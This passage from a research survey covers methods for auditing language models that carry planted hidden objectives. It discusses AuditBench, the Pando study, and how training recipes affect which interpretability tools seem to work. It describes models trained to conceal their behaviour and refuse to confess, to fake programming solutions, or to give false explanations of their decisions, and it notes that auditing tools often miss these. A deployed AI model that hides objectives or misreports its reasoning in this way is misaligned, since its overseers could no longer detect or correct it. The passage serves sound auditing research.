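Tools that examine the model's internals helped only in some cases. For models trained on documents and then trained with SFT not to confess, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations and then with SFT, they made almost no difference. With KTO instead of SFT, they lowered success by nearly four percentage points. For the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best did 2.1 points better.

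The agent also sometimes fails to use good evidence from a tool. For one model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, the agent never did. In the successful cases, evidence from a tool led to better questions. For document-trained models that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI policy.

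None of these tools compared the model with the checkpoint it came from, so AuditBench doesn't show that model diffing is worse than asking questions. Someone with two checkpoints has evidence that AuditBench's agent lacked. Still, the benchmark shows that any diffing method should have to beat a well-designed set of questions.

*Pando* (2026) makes that comparison for tools that examine a single model. The researchers trained 720 models to make decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car with certain features. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model predicted its behaviour at least as well as every internal method. Most of the internal methods tested failed when explanations were missing or false, which is when such methods are most needed.

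### From planted objectives to ordinary models

A planted objective is a fair test only if the model has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed, so if a tool doesn't find the behaviour in one of the other six, the reason may be that the planting failed.

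The training recipe also affects which tools appear to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with DPO instead of SFT, using the same hidden rules. The original models had lost some of their general chat ability, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the base model's. The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into token predictions, became better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In another set of 19 planted models, the success of the logit lens had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge.

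These are correlations, and the second set is small. Even so, they point in the opposite direction from the activation traces. Narrow training can make a method that averages activations look better than it would on an ordinary model, while damage from the same training can make the logit lens look worse. Researchers don't yet agree on the remedy. The activation study recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without removing the planted objective. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, and prefer DPO followed by averaging the weights with the original model's.

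Many planted objectives, including AuditBench's behaviours, came from example conversations and documents, so there was often no reward function to recover. Success on them shows that a method can detect a behaviour or a topic, but not that it could tell a reward for correct answers from a reward for answers that look correct, two rewards that may change a model in nearly the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which kind of planted model best resembles a future frontier model, and recommend testing tools on many kinds.

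An investigator with enough computing power can make the test much closer to the real case. They can train the same reference model with the same kind of training and a known reward, mixing in as much ordinary data as the real run probably used, and train a control without that reward. They should first confirm that the planted reward changed the model's behaviour, then have someone apply the method to both models without knowing which is which. If the method misses a reward that visibly changed behaviour, it is no reassurance that the method found no suspicious objective in the real checkpoint.
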